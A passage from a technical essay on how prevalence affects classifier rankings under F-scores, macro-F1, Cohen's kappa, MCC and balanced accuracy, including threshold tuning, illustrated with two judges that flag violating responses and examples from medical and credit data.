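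F1, usually defended as an even compromise between precision and recall, always lies between the two values because it is their harmonic mean. But Piérard and colleagues point out that it can rank classifiers in the same order as precision alone or recall alone. They propose choosing β so that the Fβ ranking lies halfway between the precision and recall rankings.

Their measure of how far apart two rankings are is the Kendall distance, the share of all pairs of classifiers that the rankings put in opposite orders. Start with β = 0, where F-beta is precision, and raise it. Each pair of classifiers ties at no more than one value of β, so each pair swaps once or not at all, and the ranking moves by single swaps from precision's order to recall's. The pair ties at

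β² = (1/precision₁ − 1/precision₂) / (1/recall₂ − 1/recall₁)

a formula that Flach and Kull had already proved in 2015. Pairs for which this is negative are those that precision and recall order alike, and no β affects them. The halfway ranking is the one reached after half of the swaps, so the best β² is the median of the tie values of the remaining pairs.

With only the two judges, there is one tie value, β = 1.20, so the method can only result in a draw. Adding a third classifier that flags everything, still at 8.3% prevalence, creates ties with judge B at β = 3.54 and with judge A at β = 5.31. The median of the three tie values is 3.54, and at that β judge A scores well above judge B.

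Adding a useless entry changed the order of two real ones, which is a weakness of the method. Under any fixed F-score, adding or removing entries cannot change the order of the others, and Piérard and colleagues themselves list this stability among their requirements for a sound ranking. The stability is lost if the organizers recompute β for each new set of entries.

Their most instructive case is CADA-RRE, a medical imaging challenge in which programs classify brain aneurysms as ruptured or unruptured from X-ray images. The organizers ranked entries by F2 because they considered finding the dangerous aneurysms more important than avoiding false alarms. Eleven of every 30 cases were positive. The 29 leaderboard entries had only 16 distinct pairs of precision and recall, but as β increases from zero, the F-score ranks those pairs in 44 different orders.

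When β is 1.508 or higher, Fβ ranks the classifiers exactly as recall does. F2 therefore gave precision no influence on the ranking, although the organizers had meant to give it some. The median of the tie values, β = 0.426, gives a ranking halfway between precision's and recall's. For a ranking that leans four to one towards recall, Piérard and colleagues use the 80th percentile instead, which is β = 0.914, slightly below F1's β of 1.

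The formula for the always-positive rule gives an F2 of 0.743 at a prevalence of 11 in 30. Calling every aneurysm ruptured would therefore have scored higher on F2 than the winner of the official ranking, which had 0.702.

CADA-RRE had few cases, and its many tied entries suggest that chance played a large part in the order. The CDnet 2014 collection, which includes "blizzard", gives broader evidence, with results for about 60 programs on each of 53 videos. On average, precision and recall ranked 62% of pairs the same way. Among the pairs they disagreed on, F1 matched the halfway ranking 78% of the time on average and 52% at worst. Simply copying precision's or recall's ranking would give 50%. The skew-insensitive F1 matched the halfway ranking 57% of the time on average.

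The best β ranged from 0.29 to 22.79 and was between 0.5 and 2 for only 35 of the videos. Prevalence predicted the best β poorly. Setting β² to the average number of false positives per program divided by the average number of false negatives did better, matching the halfway ranking 90% of the time on average.

A challenge organizer often has to announce the metric before seeing any entries. In their follow-up of October 2026, Piérard and colleagues suggest assuming a distribution of likely entrants and choosing the score from that. The choice depends heavily on the assumed distribution. If operating points are spread evenly over the whole of ROC space, the halfway ranking has ℓ = 0.616, so F1 is right only when prevalence is 38.1%, and the best β at 1% prevalence is 7.8. Restricting the spread to better-than-chance classifiers changes these figures to 32.5% and 6.9. If every entrant has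 an FPR below π and a TPR above it, which Piérard and colleagues say is the case in most real competitions, the best β at low prevalence is only about 0.8.

That last result partly supports F1, which for such a set of classifiers always matches the halfway ranking on at least 88% of the contested pairs. But being halfway between two rankings is not a reason to prefer a classifier. If a missed aneurysm does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, that ratio doesn't depend on which classifiers are being compared.

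### What macro-F1 changes

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the positive and negative classes. It is the most common metric in the 42 overview papers that Opitz examined from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions. Organizers often justify it by saying that their classes are imbalanced or that it weights every class equally.

Macro-F1 doesn't depend on which class is labelled positive, since swapping the two classes leaves the average unchanged. It also handles the constant rules better, because neither can score above 0.5. Flagging nothing gives a macro-F1 of (1 − π)/(2 − π), and flagging everything gives π/(1 + π). One of the two judges ranks first at every prevalence from 0.3% to 97.9%, a far wider range than under accuracy or F1.

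Macro-F1 gives the F1 scores of the two classes equal weight, but its ranking of the judges still depends on prevalence. The size of the negative class, for example, affects the F1 of the positive class through false positives. Collot and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.68 for judge A and 0.71 for judge B on the test set, and they object that both class F1 scores vary with prevalence. Under prior shift, the judges change places on macro-F1 at a prevalence of 15.5%, between the 11.5% and 32.0% at which they change places on the two class F1 scores.

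Averaging two scores can also fail to produce a good compromise between their rankings. In the October 2026 study, Piérard and colleagues generated random operating points in sets of 1,000, at a prevalence of 1%, and combined seven pairs of scores using arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. One pair was the Jaccard scores of the two classes, TP/(TP + FP + FN) and TN/(TN + FP + FN), which rank classifiers exactly as the two F1 scores do. Across the seven pairs, the averages were often barely better compromises than one of the two original rankings.

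A second metric, also called macro-F1, averages precision over the two classes, averages recall over them, and takes the harmonic mean of the two results. Opitz and Burst's *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) compared the two versions on 1,000 simulated data sets in which 95% of the cases belonged to one class and the classifier guessed at random. The second version gave higher scores, up to about 0.56. A coin-flipper's expected score is 0.50 under the second version and 0.37 under the first.

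The second version gives judge A 0.719 and judge B 0.712, while the first gives A 0.681 and B 0.707, so the winner on the same 1,000 responses depends on which formula is used for macro-F1. A's 0.007 margin under the second version is too small to be serious evidence for A, but a leaderboard would still show it. Only 24% of the SemEval papers in Opitz's sample gave a formula for their metric, and one team reported tuning its system to one macro-F1 before learning that the organizers were using the other.

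## Does correcting for chance remove the effect of prevalence?

Correcting for chance does not remove the effect of prevalence. Cohen's kappa and MCC give every guesser a score of 0 at every prevalence, yet the ranking of the two judges reverses at a prevalence of 14.5% under kappa and 7.0% under MCC. Scoring all guessers alike and ranking classifiers in the same order at every prevalence are separate properties of a metric. Balanced accuracy has both, because it scores every guesser 0.5 and never reverses the judges' order. Recall ranks A above B at every prevalence, but it gives a perfect score to the rule that flags everything. Accuracy and F1 have neither property.

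The formula for MCC shows where prevalence comes back in:

MCC = J · √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))]

The square root depends on q, the share of cases the classifier flags, so it differs between classifiers. In the judges' test set, 8.3% of responses are violations, but A flags 19.6% of all responses and B flags 11.6%. The square root is therefore 0.69 for A and 0.86 for B. A leads B by 0.614 to 0.491 on J, but only by 0.427 to 0.423 on MCC. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) gives the general rule that MCC is lower than J when the test set is more lopsided than the classifier's answers, and higher than J when the answers are more lopsided.

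### Two axes for credit and blame

The Tile, the map of ranking scores that Piérard and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes it possible to see both properties at once. Each point (a, b) in a square with sides of length 1 stands for the score

[a · TP + (1 − a) · TN] / [a · TP + (1 − a) · TN + b · FN + (1 − b) · FP]

The horizontal axis, a, sets the weight of true positives relative to true negatives. The vertical axis, b, sets the weight of false negatives relative to false positives. Accuracy weights all four outcomes equally, so it sits at the center, (½, ½). F1 ignores true negatives and weights both errors equally, so it sits at (1, ½), halfway up the right-hand side.

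Balanced accuracy and kappa can be placed on the Tile only when the prevalence π is fixed, and their positions depend on π. Balanced accuracy gives both classes the same total weight, so each positive case counts 1/π and each negative case 1/(1 − π). Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are 1 − π and π. The same weights apply to correct answers and errors, so balanced accuracy is at (1 − π, 1 − π).

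Kappa ranks classifiers by J/E, where E is the error rate, FP + FN. Both errors count equally in E, so b is ½. To find a, write J as TP/π + TN/(1 − π) − 1 and E as 1 − TP − TN. Then

(1 − π)² · TP + π² · TN = π(1 − π)(J + E)

Dividing both sides by E leaves a constant times (J/E + 1) on the right, which ranks classifiers in the same order as kappa. So kappa weights true positives and true negatives in the ratio (1 − π)² to π², and is at the point ((1 − π)² / [(1 − π)² + π²], ½).

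| Metric | π = 0.2 | π = 0.5 | π = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| F1 | (1.00, 0.50) | (1.00, 0.50) | (1.00, 0.50) |
| Balanced accuracy | (0.80, 0.80) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.20, 0.20) |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.94, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.06, 0.50) |

When half the cases are positive (π = 0.5), kappa equals J, and accuracy and balanced accuracy both equal (J + 1)/2, so all three metrics rank classifiers identically.

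Which points on the Tile treat all guessers alike? Setting the score of the rule that flags nothing equal to the score of the rule that flags everything gives

π² · ab = (1 − π)² · (1 − a)(1 − b)

Every other guesser then ties with those two rules. This equation describes a curve from negative predictive value in one corner to precision in the opposite corner. Balanced accuracy is the point where the curve crosses the rising diagonal, and kappa is the point where it crosses the horizontal midline. The curve has infinitely many other points, which also give all guessers equal scores but rank real classifiers differently.

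The square used earlier to locate the judges' crossovers is the Tile after a prior shift to 50% positives. On this version, the curve becomes the falling diagonal at every prevalence. Kappa moves along this diagonal as prevalence rises, so guessers always tie under kappa, but the order of other classifiers can change. Balanced accuracy stays at the center.

Piérard and colleagues also applied Cohen's correction to other scores. The correction subtracts the score that a guesser with the same number of flags would get, then divides by the difference between the maximum score and the guesser's score. The corrected scores all lie on the guessers' curve, and those with the same b share a point. Accuracy and F1 both have b = ½, so chance-corrected F1 ranks classifiers exactly as kappa does, and the two scores are equal. Piérard and colleagues call this "an enormous loss of diversity", because scores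 with the same b can rank classifiers differently before the correction but not after it.

### Four classifiers at three prevalences

The previous section used part of a toy example from the same article, comparing the two constant rules with a classifier that is right on 70% of each class (classifier 1 below). The full example adds classifier 2, which is right on 80% of the positives and 50% of the negatives. Piérard and colleagues color each point of the Tile by whichever of the four ranks first there, at prevalences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The borders between the colored regions are straight at 0.5 and bend at the other two prevalences. The table gives the winner and its score for four familiar metrics.

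| Metric | π = 0.2 | π = 0.5 | π = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | flags nothing, 0.800 | classifier 1, 0.700 | flags everything, 0.800 |
| F1 | classifier 1, 0.483 | classifier 1, 0.700 | flags everything, 0.889 |
| Balanced accuracy | classifier 1, 0.700 | classifier 1, 0.700 | classifier 1, 0.700 |
| Cohen's kappa | classifier 1, 0.299 | classifier 1, 0.400 | classifier 1, 0.299 |

Chance correction, as in balanced accuracy and kappa, guarantees only that a constant rule can never beat a classifier that is better than chance. In the table, classifier 1 scores higher than classifier 2 under both metrics. Its lead under balanced accuracy, 0.70 to 0.65, is the same at any prevalence. Under kappa it leads by 0.299 to 0.270 at a prevalence of 80%, but classifier 2 scores higher once prevalence passes 91.7%.

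### Kappa and MCC as averages of precision and recall

MCC has no place on the Tile. Its relation to kappa comes from a result in Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, which expresses both metrics through the same two coefficients. The coefficients turn out to be recall and precision, each corrected for chance. A guesser that flags a share q of the cases has a recall of q and a precision of π, so the corrected versions are

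- corrected recall = (recall − q) / (1 − q)
- corrected precision = (precision − π) / (1 − π)

Kappa is the harmonic mean of chance-corrected precision and chance-corrected recall, just as F1 is the harmonic mean of the uncorrected values. MCC is the geometric mean of the corrected values (the square root of their product). The harmonic mean of two positive numbers is never larger than their geometric mean, so if a classifier beats chance, its kappa is never higher than its MCC. The two are equal when the classifier makes as many false positives as false negatives.

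Suppose a test set keeps gaining negatives that the classifier gets right, while TP, FP and FN stay the same. Then q and π shrink towards 0, the corrections vanish, and kappa approaches F1. MCC approaches √(precision · recall), the Fowlkes–Mallows index. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves the limit for MCC and checks the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The motivating case is object detection, where a program draws boxes around objects in an image. There are practically unlimited places where it correctly drew no box, so nobody can count the true negatives. Ecologists had noticed the same limit earlier. They measure how often two species occur together, and they didn't want the result to depend on how many sites with neither species were in the survey.

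The judges show how fast this happens. In the table, the larger test set adds 9,000 safe responses that both judges pass correctly.

| | Kappa | F1 | MCC | √(precision · recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, 1,000 responses | 0.379 | 0.452 | 0.427 | 0.494 |
| Judge A, 10,000 responses | 0.445 | 0.452 | 0.488 | 0.494 |
| Judge B, 1,000 responses | 0.416 | 0.472 | 0.423 | 0.479 |
| Judge B, 10,000 responses | 0.467 | 0.472 | 0.474 | 0.479 |

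Under a prior shift the limits are different, because false positives grow in proportion to the negatives. All four scores fall towards 0 as positives become rare, so only their rankings of classifiers can be compared. In the limit, kappa still agrees with F1, since both rank classifiers by TPR/FPR. MCC ranks them by J/√[FPR(1 − FPR)] and the Fowlkes–Mallows index by TPR/√FPR, and these two rankings are similar but not identical when false positive rates are small.

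Which classifier has the higher MCC can depend on how positives become rare. Adding the 9,000 easy negatives lowers the prevalence to 0.8% and leaves A ahead, 0.488 to 0.474, but a prior shift to 1% puts B ahead, 0.180 to 0.171.

### Why the judges swap at different prevalences

F1, kappa and MCC differ in which mean of precision and recall they take, and in whether they first correct precision and recall for chance. The Fowlkes–Mallows index is the fourth combination of these choices, and each of the four metrics has a crossover prevalence.

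| | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain precision and recall | Fowlkes–Mallows, 3.7% | F1, 11.5% |
| Corrected precision and recall | MCC, 7.0% | Cohen's kappa, 14.5% |

Judge A has better recall and judge B has better precision. A harmonic mean is closer to the smaller of its two inputs, and at low prevalence that is precision for both judges. So the metrics in the right-hand column tend to favour B, and prevalence has to rise further before A scores higher.

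The correction for chance also helps B. On the original test set, it subtracts 0.083 from both classifiers' precision, which raises B's relative lead in precision from 26% to 35%. A's relative lead in recall grows less, from 34% to 37%. The ranking on MCC depends only on these corrected leads, and A's is slightly larger, so A is ahead by only 0.004.

For Collot and colleagues' second pair of judges, the two geometric means have the higher crossovers instead, 28.6% for the Fowlkes–Mallows index and 61.9% for MCC. These judges find at most a quarter of the positives and raise hardly any false alarms, so recall is lower than precision and the harmonic mean tends to favour the judge with higher recall.

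### The kappa paradox

Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to measure agreement between two people rating the same cases, and the complaint that it depends on prevalence first arose in that setting. In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described what became known as the kappa paradox, in which two raters can agree on nearly every case and still have a low kappa. In 1993, Byrt, Bishop and Carlin separated the effect of prevalence on kappa from that of bias, a difference in how often the two raters say yes.

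A classifier that is right on 90% of each class has an accuracy of 0.90 at any prevalence, but its kappa is 0.80 when half the cases are positive, 0.43 at 5% and 0.14 at 1%. In *On the Dynamics of Classification Measures for Imbalanced and Streaming Data*, Brzezinski, Stefanowski and colleagues (2019) listed every possible confusion matrix for 160 cases, at class ratios from 1:15 to 15:1, and plotted the distribution of each metric's scores. The distribution of balanced accuracy has the same shape at every ratio. As the classes become less equal, MCC values bunch around 0 and high kappas become harder to reach. The method treats every confusion matrix as equally likely, which is not true for real classifiers, so the results describe the metrics rather than what a benchmark would find.

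The bias effect concerns raters, or classifiers, with the same accuracy on the same cases. Take 100 cases, 60 of them positive. One classifier flags 70 cases, 45 of them correctly, and another flags 30, 25 of them correctly. Both classify 60 of the 100 cases correctly, but the first has a kappa of 0.13 and the second 0.26. This seemed odd when kappa was used to compare raters, because 30 flags is further than 70 from the 60 actual positives. It makes sense for classifiers because kappa ranks them by J/E, and the second has the same E but a higher J (0.29 against 0.125).

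Byrt and colleagues suggested reporting an adjusted kappa alongside the usual one. The adjustment removes the paradox by removing the correction for chance. With two classes, the adjusted kappa is 2 × accuracy − 1, so it ranks classifiers exactly as accuracy does. It stays at 0.80 for the 90% classifier at all three prevalences, but a rule that flags nothing gets 0.98 at a prevalence of 1%.

Vach replied in 2005 that kappa's dependence on prevalence is not a defect. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, and that maximum is very small when 99% of cases are negative. At a prevalence of 1%, only 8% of the cases that the 90% classifier flags are positive, and always answering "negative" would be right more often. A kappa of 0.14 is therefore a fair description of how the classifier does on that test set, but it is a mistake to assume that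 its kappa will be the same on the next one.

Delgado and Tibau accept that this part of the paradox seems harmless in machine learning, where people compare classifiers on the same test set and so at the same prevalence. They object to kappa because it can still score a worse classifier higher than a better one on the same data. They compared kappa with MCC over families of confusion matrices and found that the two diverge as the errors concentrate in a single cell. The judges' errors also concentrate in this way as violations become rare. At a prevalence of 1%, 98% of judge A's errors are false alarms, and its kappa is 0.077 while its MCC is 0.171.

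Whether this counts against kappa depends on what "worse" means, and Delgado and Tibau use MCC's behavior as their reference. On the judges' 1,000 responses, kappa ranks B first and MCC ranks A first. The counts alone don't determine which judge is better, because that also depends on how many extra false alarms are acceptable to catch one more violation. Delgado and Tibau's examples usefully show that kappa and MCC can disagree, but a reader who started from kappa could use them against MCC.

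### A classifier whose alarms are mostly false

The longest-running dispute is over whether to use MCC or balanced accuracy. Chicco and colleagues recommend MCC by default, mainly because a high MCC guarantees high recall, specificity, precision and negative predictive value. A high balanced accuracy guarantees high recall, high specificity and either high precision or high negative predictive value, but it is impossible to tell which without knowing the prevalence. *The MCC-F1 curve* (Cao, Chicco and Hoffman, 2020) objects more bluntly that balanced accuracy cannot detect poor precision when the classes are imbalanced.

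Chicco and colleagues give the example of a test with a recall of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.95, applied where about one person in 1,000 is ill. Its J is 0.94, but only about 2% of the people it flags are ill, and its MCC is 0.136. To show how this affects a ranking, the table compares it with a hypothetical test that finds fewer of the sick but rarely flags healthy people. Both are applied to 100,000 people, 100 of them ill.

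| | Sensitive test | Cautious test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Sick people found | 99 | 80 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.019 | 0.445 |
| Balanced accuracy | **0.970** | 0.900 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.036 | **0.571** |
| MCC | 0.135 | **0.596** |

The sensitive test ranks first on balanced accuracy, even though 98% of its alarms are false. The cautious test scores much higher on kappa and MCC, and it leads on both until prevalence reaches about 18%.

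The right ranking depends on what happens after an alarm. The sensitive test finds 19 more sick people but raises 4,895 more false alarms, or about 258 for each extra person found. Balanced accuracy at this prevalence counts one missed case as heavily as 999 false alarms, because there are 999 healthy people for every sick one, so it ranks the sensitive test higher. Many doctors would agree if an alarm led to a cheap second test, but not if it led to surgery. Chicco and colleagues make a similar point about their own example, where a positive result raises the chance of illness 19-fold and a negative one makes illness extremely unlikely, so the test could still be useful for deciding who needs further tests.

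They also list three situations in which they would not use MCC. The first is when one class, or one direction of error, matters more than the other. They suggest F1 if positives matter most, balanced accuracy if classifying the existing cases correctly matters more than making trustworthy predictions, and markedness (precision plus negative predictive value minus 1) if trustworthy predictions matter more.

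The second exception is comparing classifiers tested on different data. One published classifier has a recall and specificity of 0.7 on balanced data, and another has 0.8 for both on data where 5% of cases are positive. Their MCCs are 0.4 and 0.3, so a reader comparing the MCCs would choose the first. But the second has higher recall and specificity, and would have the higher MCC on either test set.

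The third exception is measuring how close a classifier is to guessing. Chicco and colleagues imagine students who copy the correct answers to a quarter, half or three quarters of a yes/no exam and guess the rest. J always equals the share copied, because the guesses add as much to the false positive rate as to the true positive rate. MCC can differ from the share copied. Suppose 5% of the correct answers are "yes" and a student copies half of the answers and tosses a coin for the others. J is then 0.50, MCC is 0.24 and kappa is 0.16. All three metrics are 0 for a student who guesses every answer, but they differ in how far above chance they place the student who copied half.

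These exceptions apply to many datasets. Chicco and colleagues point out that the prevalence in a medical dataset is often arbitrary, because it depends on how many healthy people the researchers recruited for comparison. In that case, they write, it might be best to ignore MCC and the other metrics that depend on prevalence. The same reasoning applies to a benchmark whose builders chose its class mix for convenience.

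In their one experiment with real data, Chicco and colleagues trained four classifiers to distinguish 40 colon cancer patients from 22 healthy people by gene activity. A decision tree ranked first on MCC and a naive Bayes classifier ranked last, while the naive Bayes classifier ranked first on balanced accuracy. But the four MCCs ranged only from 0.408 to 0.447, each was an average over ten random splits with about a dozen people in the test set, and Chicco and colleagues chose not to account for uncertainty. The experiment illustrates that the metrics rank classifiers differently, but it can't show which ranking put the best classifier first.

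Researchers who follow the recommendation don't always heed its exceptions. *HoarePrompt* (2025), a paper on judging whether programs are correct, cites Chicco and Jurman and uses MCC as its main metric because it "remains informative even under class imbalance". MCC does remain informative in the sense that a useless rule still scores 0, but its value changes with the share of incorrect programs in the test set, and the ranking of the systems can change too.

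### Five properties, and what they leave out

Opitz approached the question from the other side, by writing down properties that researchers seem to want from a metric and checking which metrics have them. There are five:

- Monotonicity: an extra correct answer never lowers the score, and an extra error never raises it.
- Class sensitivity: the score depends on which classes the correct answers and errors belong to, and not just on how many there are.
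- Class decomposability: the score is an average of one score per class.
- Prevalence invariance: rescaling the classes leaves the score unchanged.
- Chance correction: guessers cannot score above a known limit that depends only on the number of classes.

| Metric | Monotonic | Class-sensitive | Decomposable | Prevalence-invariant | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes | no | no | no | no |
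| Macro-F1 (average of class F1s) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes, at most 1/n |
| Balanced accuracy | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, always 1/n |
| Cohen's kappa | no | yes | no | no | yes, always 0 |
| MCC | no | yes | no | no | yes, always 0 |

Here n is the number of classes. Balanced accuracy is the two-class case of what Opitz calls macro recall, which is the only one of these metrics with all five properties. Opitz's definition of chance correction is looser than the one in the rest of this discussion, since macro-F1 meets it even though different guessers get different macro-F1 scores.

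The table's missing marks for monotonicity matter less when there are only two classes. Opitz gives an example in which added errors raise MCC from 0 to 0.07, but this needs three or more classes. With two, the numerator of both MCC and kappa is proportional to TP · TN − FP · FN, which an extra error can only lower or leave unchanged, and an extra error never makes either denominator smaller. So a classifier that is better than chance can't raise its score by making another mistake. The missing marks for prevalence invariance do matter, because the lack of invariance is why the judges swap ranks.

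Opitz also shows that rescaling the classes to equal size turns kappa into a version of balanced accuracy, with the same ranking. MCC can still rank classifiers differently after this rescaling, because it divides by a term that depends on how many cases the classifier flags, which favors classifiers that give one answer much more often than the other. In Collot and colleagues' second pair of judges, at a prevalence of 50%, the first has a recall of 0.25 and an FPR of 0.025, and the second has a recall of 0.20 and an FPR of 0. The first has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.613 to 0.600, but the second has the higher MCC, 0.333 to 0.327. A balanced MCC, computed as if the classes were equal in size, therefore removes the effect of prevalence but can still disagree with balanced accuracy about which classifier is better.

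Counting properties can't settle which metric is best either, and Opitz declines to name one. The list includes prevalence invariance but not sensitivity to poor precision, the property Chicco and colleagues care about most. No metric can have both in full. With the same recall and specificity, the sensitive test has a precision of 95% when half the people it examines are ill and 2% when one in 1,000 is. A score that drops when most alarms become false therefore has to depend on prevalence.

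## What happens when the threshold is tuned to the metric, or left out?

So far each classifier has had one fixed operating point. Changing a model's threshold moves it to another point in ROC space, and its builder usually picks the threshold that does best on the chosen metric. That threshold can change with prevalence, so prevalence can affect the classifier itself as well as its score. Suppose judges A and B were the same model at a loose and a strict threshold. Tuning for F1 would pick the loose threshold when more than 11.5% of responses are violations and the strict one when fewer are. Tuning for accuracy would make the same switch at 26.6%.

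### The threshold that maximizes accuracy

Suppose a model computes the true probability that a case is positive, given its features. Flagging is then more likely right than wrong when that probability is above ½, so ½ is the best threshold for accuracy. Bayes' rule splits the odds into two factors:

odds of being positive = [π / (1 − π)] · density ratio

The density ratio is how many times as common the case's features are among positives as among negatives. A prior shift leaves it unchanged. The odds that the case is positive pass 1, and the probability passes ½, when the density ratio passes (1 − π)/π, the number of negatives per positive. A threshold of ½ therefore requires a much higher density ratio when positives are rare.

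A model trained on balanced data may give a case a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9. If only 1% of cases are positive, the correct odds are 9/99, a probability of about 8%. Williams (2021) notes in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* that changing the prevalence of the training data shifts the log-odds of every case by the same amount. In principle this moves the threshold without changing the order of the cases, although a real model that has seen very few positives may also rank them less accurately.

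### Half of the best F1

The best threshold for F1 depends on how good the model is. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that it equals half the best F1 the model can reach, provided its probabilities are accurate. To see why, write F1 as

F1 = 2 · TP / (flagged cases + positive cases)

If a classifier flags m more cases, of which a share p are positive, the numerator of F1 grows by 2pm and the denominator by m, so F1 rises only if 2p is greater than the current F1. Flagging cases in order from the most probable down therefore raises F1 until p has dropped to F1/2. The same argument gives a threshold of F-beta/(1 + β²) for the other F-scores.

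The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it can't exceed 1/2. It also depends on the other cases in the batch. If a case has a 0.1 probability of being positive and every other case is less likely to be positive, the classifier labels it positive. In a large batch where every other case has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the classifier labels the same case negative.

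A model with no information gives every case the probability π, which is always above half of its best F1, so it maximizes F1 by flagging every case. Lipton and colleagues show this effect in a system that tags medical articles with 26,853 subject labels. If the model has lost the features that predict a rare label, tuning for macro-F1 makes it attach that label to many articles.

Many models' scores are not accurate probabilities, so builders search for the best threshold on data with known labels. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that this search can reach the best possible F-score whenever the scores put cases in the same order as the true probabilities, but it can't correct a wrong order. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) tested threshold tuning on synthetic, highly imbalanced data where the best possible F1 was 67.5%. Before tuning, no model exceeded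 58.0%. After tuning, two support vector machines reached the maximum, while logistic regression got no higher than 56.5%.

### Recall as prevalence falls from 30% to 1%

Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, studied what threshold tuning does as positives become rare. They drew positives and negatives from two-dimensional normal distributions with the same spread and centers two standard deviations apart, and lowered the prevalence in steps from 30% to 1% without changing either distribution. They fitted a logistic regression, which is the correct model for such data, and searched a fine grid for the threshold that maximized each metric.

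The table gives the recall of the best classifier under each metric. The last three columns are their modified metrics, explained below.

| π | F1.5 | MCC | F0.5 | Modified F | Modified MCC, d = 0.1 | Modified MCC, d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.871 | 0.767 | 0.612 | 0.867 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| 10% | 0.723 | 0.579 | 0.445 | 0.814 | 0.723 | 0.707 |
| 5% | 0.612 | 0.513 | 0.319 | 0.789 | 0.678 | 0.667 |
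| 2.5% | 0.532 | 0.399 | 0.290 | 0.784 | 0.727 | 0.637 |
| 1% | 0.429 | 0.315 | 0.183 | 0.764 | 0.704 | 0.641 |

The MCC-optimal classifier finds 77% of the positives at 30% prevalence and 32% at 1%, while the F0.5-optimal classifier finds 61% and 18%. The positives were no harder to recognize at 1%, and the model was of the same kind throughout. The accuracy-optimal recall in this setting works out at 72% and 10%, and the balanced-accuracy optimum is always at a density ratio of 1, with a recall of 84%.

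As positives become rarer, the thresholds on the probability scale fall, from 0.426 to 0.166 for MCC, but the probabilities themselves fall faster. When converted to density ratios, the thresholds therefore rise, from 1.7 to 19.7 for MCC and from 4.2 to 46.2 for F0.5.

### Why the required evidence keeps rising

Take a classifier that is already the best under some metric, and let it flag a small extra group of cases. The gain is the group's share of all positives times what the metric pays for a unit of TPR. The loss is its share of all negatives times what the metric pays for a unit of specificity. At the best threshold the gain and the loss cancel, so the density ratio there must equal the second price divided by the first. Holzmann and Klar prove this for every metric that increases with both TPR and specificity, by taking a derivative over the space of all classifiers. The prices are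 the metric's partial derivatives at the classifier's own operating point:

- For accuracy, the ratio of prices is (1 − π)/π.
- For balanced accuracy, it is 1.
- For an F-score, it is TPR/(FPR + ℓ), where ℓ = β²π/(1 − π).

The density ratio at the F-score's optimal threshold equals the slope by which F-scores rank classifiers. As π approaches 0, ℓ vanishes and the slope becomes TPR/FPR, the average density ratio of the flagged negatives. This average is higher than the threshold, so raising the threshold always increases the slope. With bell-shaped distributions, the increase continues however high the threshold goes. When one case in 10,000 is positive, the F1-optimal threshold in this setting is a density ratio of 215, and recall is 5%.

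Kappa behaves like F1 in this limit. When few negatives are flagged, a small rise in FPR lowers MCC by about TPR/(2 × FPR) times as much as an equal rise in TPR raises it, so the best threshold for MCC stops rising at a finite value. For these two distributions, that value is a density ratio of about 110, where recall is about 9%.

Holzmann and Klar call a metric robust if the density-ratio threshold that maximises it stays below a fixed bound at every prevalence up to ½. The optimal classifier then flags every case with a density ratio above the bound, however rare positives are. Their modified MCC adds a constant d to q(1 − q), the variance of the classifier's predictions. Ordinary MCC divides by the square root of this variance, which favours classifiers that flag very few cases. With d = 0.1 the bound is 6, which guarantees a recall of at least 54% in their simulation. As d grows, the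 modified MCC approaches J. Their modified kappa is a weighted average of kappa and J, and their modified F-score adds a constant to the denominator.

The higher recall comes with more false alarms. Out of 100,000 cases at 1% prevalence, the MCC-optimal classifier finds 315 of the 1,000 positives and raises about 600 false alarms. The classifier that is optimal under the modified MCC with d = 0.1 finds 704 positives and raises about 7,000 false alarms, which is about 16 extra false alarms for each extra positive. Holzmann and Klar treat the low recall as a defect of the ordinary metrics, which is fair if missing a positive is much worse than raising 16 false alarms. If it is less bad than that, the classifier that is optimal under the ordinary MCC is the better one.

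### What this does to a ranking

When every model is tuned, a leaderboard compares each model's best point on its own ROC curve. At low prevalence that point is at the far left, so the ranking depends on how well each model picks out its few most obvious positives, and a model tuned to find most of the positives ranks lower. At 1% prevalence, Holzmann and Klar's model has an MCC of 0.32 at its MCC-optimal threshold, but only 0.18 at the threshold that maximizes balanced accuracy, where it finds 84% of the positives. A weaker model, with the two classes only 1.5 standard deviations apart, also reaches 0.18 when tuned to find about a quarter of the positives.

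Holzmann and Klar found the same pattern in 150,000 consumer credit records, 6.7% of which had a serious delinquency. They compared logistic regression with random forests and gradient boosting, two methods that combine many decision trees. They also lowered the prevalence to 1.4% by keeping a random fifth of the positives. The recall of the MCC-optimal random forest then fell from 0.540 to 0.249, and that of gradient boosting from 0.478 to 0.117. Under the modified MCC with d = 0.1, recall fell less, from 0.669 to 0.621 for the random forest and from 0.654 to 0.549 for gradient boosting.

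The order of the models changed too. Under F0.5, gradient boosting was narrowly first at 6.7% prevalence, scoring 0.462 to the random forest's 0.461 and logistic regression's 0.341. At 1.4% it was last, scoring 0.116 to the random forest's 0.169 and logistic regression's 0.131. The 0.116 rests on about 16 correctly flagged borrowers, so it is weak evidence that gradient boosting is worse at 1.4%.

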